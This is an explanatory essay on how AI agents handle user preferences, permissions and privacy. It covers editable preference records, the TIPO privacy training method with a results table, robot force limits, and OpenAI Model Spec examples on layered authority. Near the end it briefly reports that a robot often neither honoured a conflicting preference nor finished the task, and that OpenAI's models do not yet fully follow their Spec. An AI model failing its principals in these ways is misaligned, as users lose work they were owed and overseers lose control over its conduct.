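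Long and Chilton argue that users should be able to see and edit an agent's record of their preferences, permissions and past choices, and that the agent should ask whether an arrangement is meant to last. For example, it could ask whether to keep the $100 rule for future trips, or say that the company account is working again and offer to switch back. *SPEAR* is a position paper and has no experiment showing that people would use such controls. The reminder about the company account seems more promising than the editable record, because a user who accepts the card to save time is unlikely to look through a settings page.

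To edit a preference, users must also be able to read it. They can easily correct "Personal card: this trip only", but the numbers in a latent user variable would mean nothing to them. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI's updated Spec applies a similar principle to memory. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows them the assumption and lets them correct it.

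A standing instruction can also conflict with a later request. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report, describes an example from the Spec in which a user asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, the model should check once, then order it if they confirm the exception. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without checking, because the instruction wasn't about sweets for other people.

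thezvi objects that users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with a rule that takes real effort to undo. This is a reasonable complaint, since an impulsive person can confirm an exception as impulsively as they ordered the cake. But a rule that the user can't easily lift will also stop them after they have sincerely changed their mind, and the agent can't reliably tell these cases apart.

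### The same errand with different exposure

Permissions matter most when they expose personal information. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate phone apps for users with different attitudes to privacy. Two people might ask an agent to open the same video link. The agent uses a private browser window, refuses tracking and clears the history afterwards for the user who wants more privacy, while for the other it accepts the default settings and goes straight to the video. Both requests succeed, but the second user gives away more personal information.

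Eight annotators recorded 151 tasks on phones, performing each once as a "privacy-first" user and once as a "utility-first" user, who puts convenience ahead of privacy. The recordings average about 27 steps, only a few of which concern privacy.

This makes ordinary preference training inefficient. The program compares the preferred recording with the other one step by step, but they often differ in length, so it fills the gaps with blank steps. The agent can end up learning about the blanks, or about taps that are the same for everybody. Lin and colleagues' method, TIPO, skips the positions where the preferred recording is blank and gives every other step a weight:

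weight = (difference in preference score / largest possible difference)^γ

Here γ controls how strongly training concentrates on the most revealing steps. Suppose refusing tracking scores 4 points higher than accepting it for a privacy-first user, the largest possible difference is 5, and γ is 1. This step then gets a weight of 0.8, while tapping the search bar, which both users do, gets 0.

| | Untrained | Ordinary preference training | TIPO |
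|---|---|---|---|
| Steps matching the human recording | 39.3% | 65.3% | 65.6% |
| Agreement with the user's privacy attitude | 40.7 | 31.9 | 46.2 |
| Tasks handled differently for the two users | 48.1% | 59.3% | 66.7% |

The untrained model's agreement score is misleadingly high because the model tended to take the convenient option for everyone, which suited half of the users. The model trained with TIPO behaved more appropriately than the one given ordinary preference training, and it matched at least as many of the recorded steps. But the percentages in the last row fit a test set of 27 tasks, in which case the two methods differ by only two tasks. The annotators were also acting out two extreme attitudes, whereas a real person might guard their bank details but not care who knows what shoes they buy.

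An agent that isn't sure which kind of user it has should lean towards privacy. If it wrongly refuses an app access to the user's contacts, the user can grant access later, whereas an app that was wrongly allowed access may have copied the contacts before the user can revoke it.

### What an agent should refuse

Those contacts are other people's phone numbers, so those people's preferences count too. Clubic reports a similar case from the Spec, in which the model writes an invitation to the birthday of the user's friend Leo, knowing that Leo has recently stopped drinking. The model should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety to the guests.

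Nguyen and colleagues observe that when a robot is wrong about how much force a user wants, the problem is one of safety as well as quality. They describe a humanoid robot controller that takes a force limit as an input. Its designers varied the limit between 5 and 15 newtons during training. At 5 newtons the robot can hold a balloon, and at 15 it can help someone stand up. On the physical robot, the arm gave way when pushed with about 10 newtons, whereas with two stiffer controllers it took 24.6 and 51.1 newtons.

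A designer could let users choose any value within this range and ignore requests outside it:

force limit = the user's request, raised to 5 if it is lower and cut to 15 if it is higher

A user who asks for 40 newtons would then get 15. A setting inside the range can still be wrong for the situation. Someone who has chosen 5 newtons for gentleness may need more support when getting out of a chair. Nguyen and colleagues add that an explicit limit is easy to inspect and reverse, because changing it doesn't require retraining.

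Clatterbuck and colleagues raise the same issue for risk. If an agent represents its user, it should copy the user's attitude to risk, but copying a reckless user could endanger other people. If the agent is more like a tool, developers should set its attitude to risk or limit that attitude to a narrow range. There is little reason to restrict a taste for risky restaurant bookings, which harms nobody else, but more reason to restrict a taste for risky driving.

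OpenAI ranks these claims explicitly in its Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. thezvi adds that only OpenAI can change the Spec's root-level rules, but a user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and context alone can override a guideline.

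The October update moved the principle about controlling side effects from root level to user level. For the robot that may dirty a carpet, avoiding the carpet is now a default that its owner can waive. thezvi regrets the change, but it seems right for carpets, as long as higher-level rules still protect other people.

Clubic's examples show the limits of a user's permission. In one, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices of less than $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the model should stop, because a new account number is a common sign of fraud and the user agreed only to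 pay the supplier.

An agent can therefore refuse one way of doing a task without refusing the task itself. The model can still ask the airline politely, and the humanoid can still help someone up with 15 newtons of force. But an agent has to notice the conflict first, and in LIBERO-PeRM's tests of preferences that clashed with the task, the robot often neither followed the preference nor completed the task.

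Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A spending limit set at the bank or a force limit built into the robot's motors would hold even if the model didn't follow its instructions.
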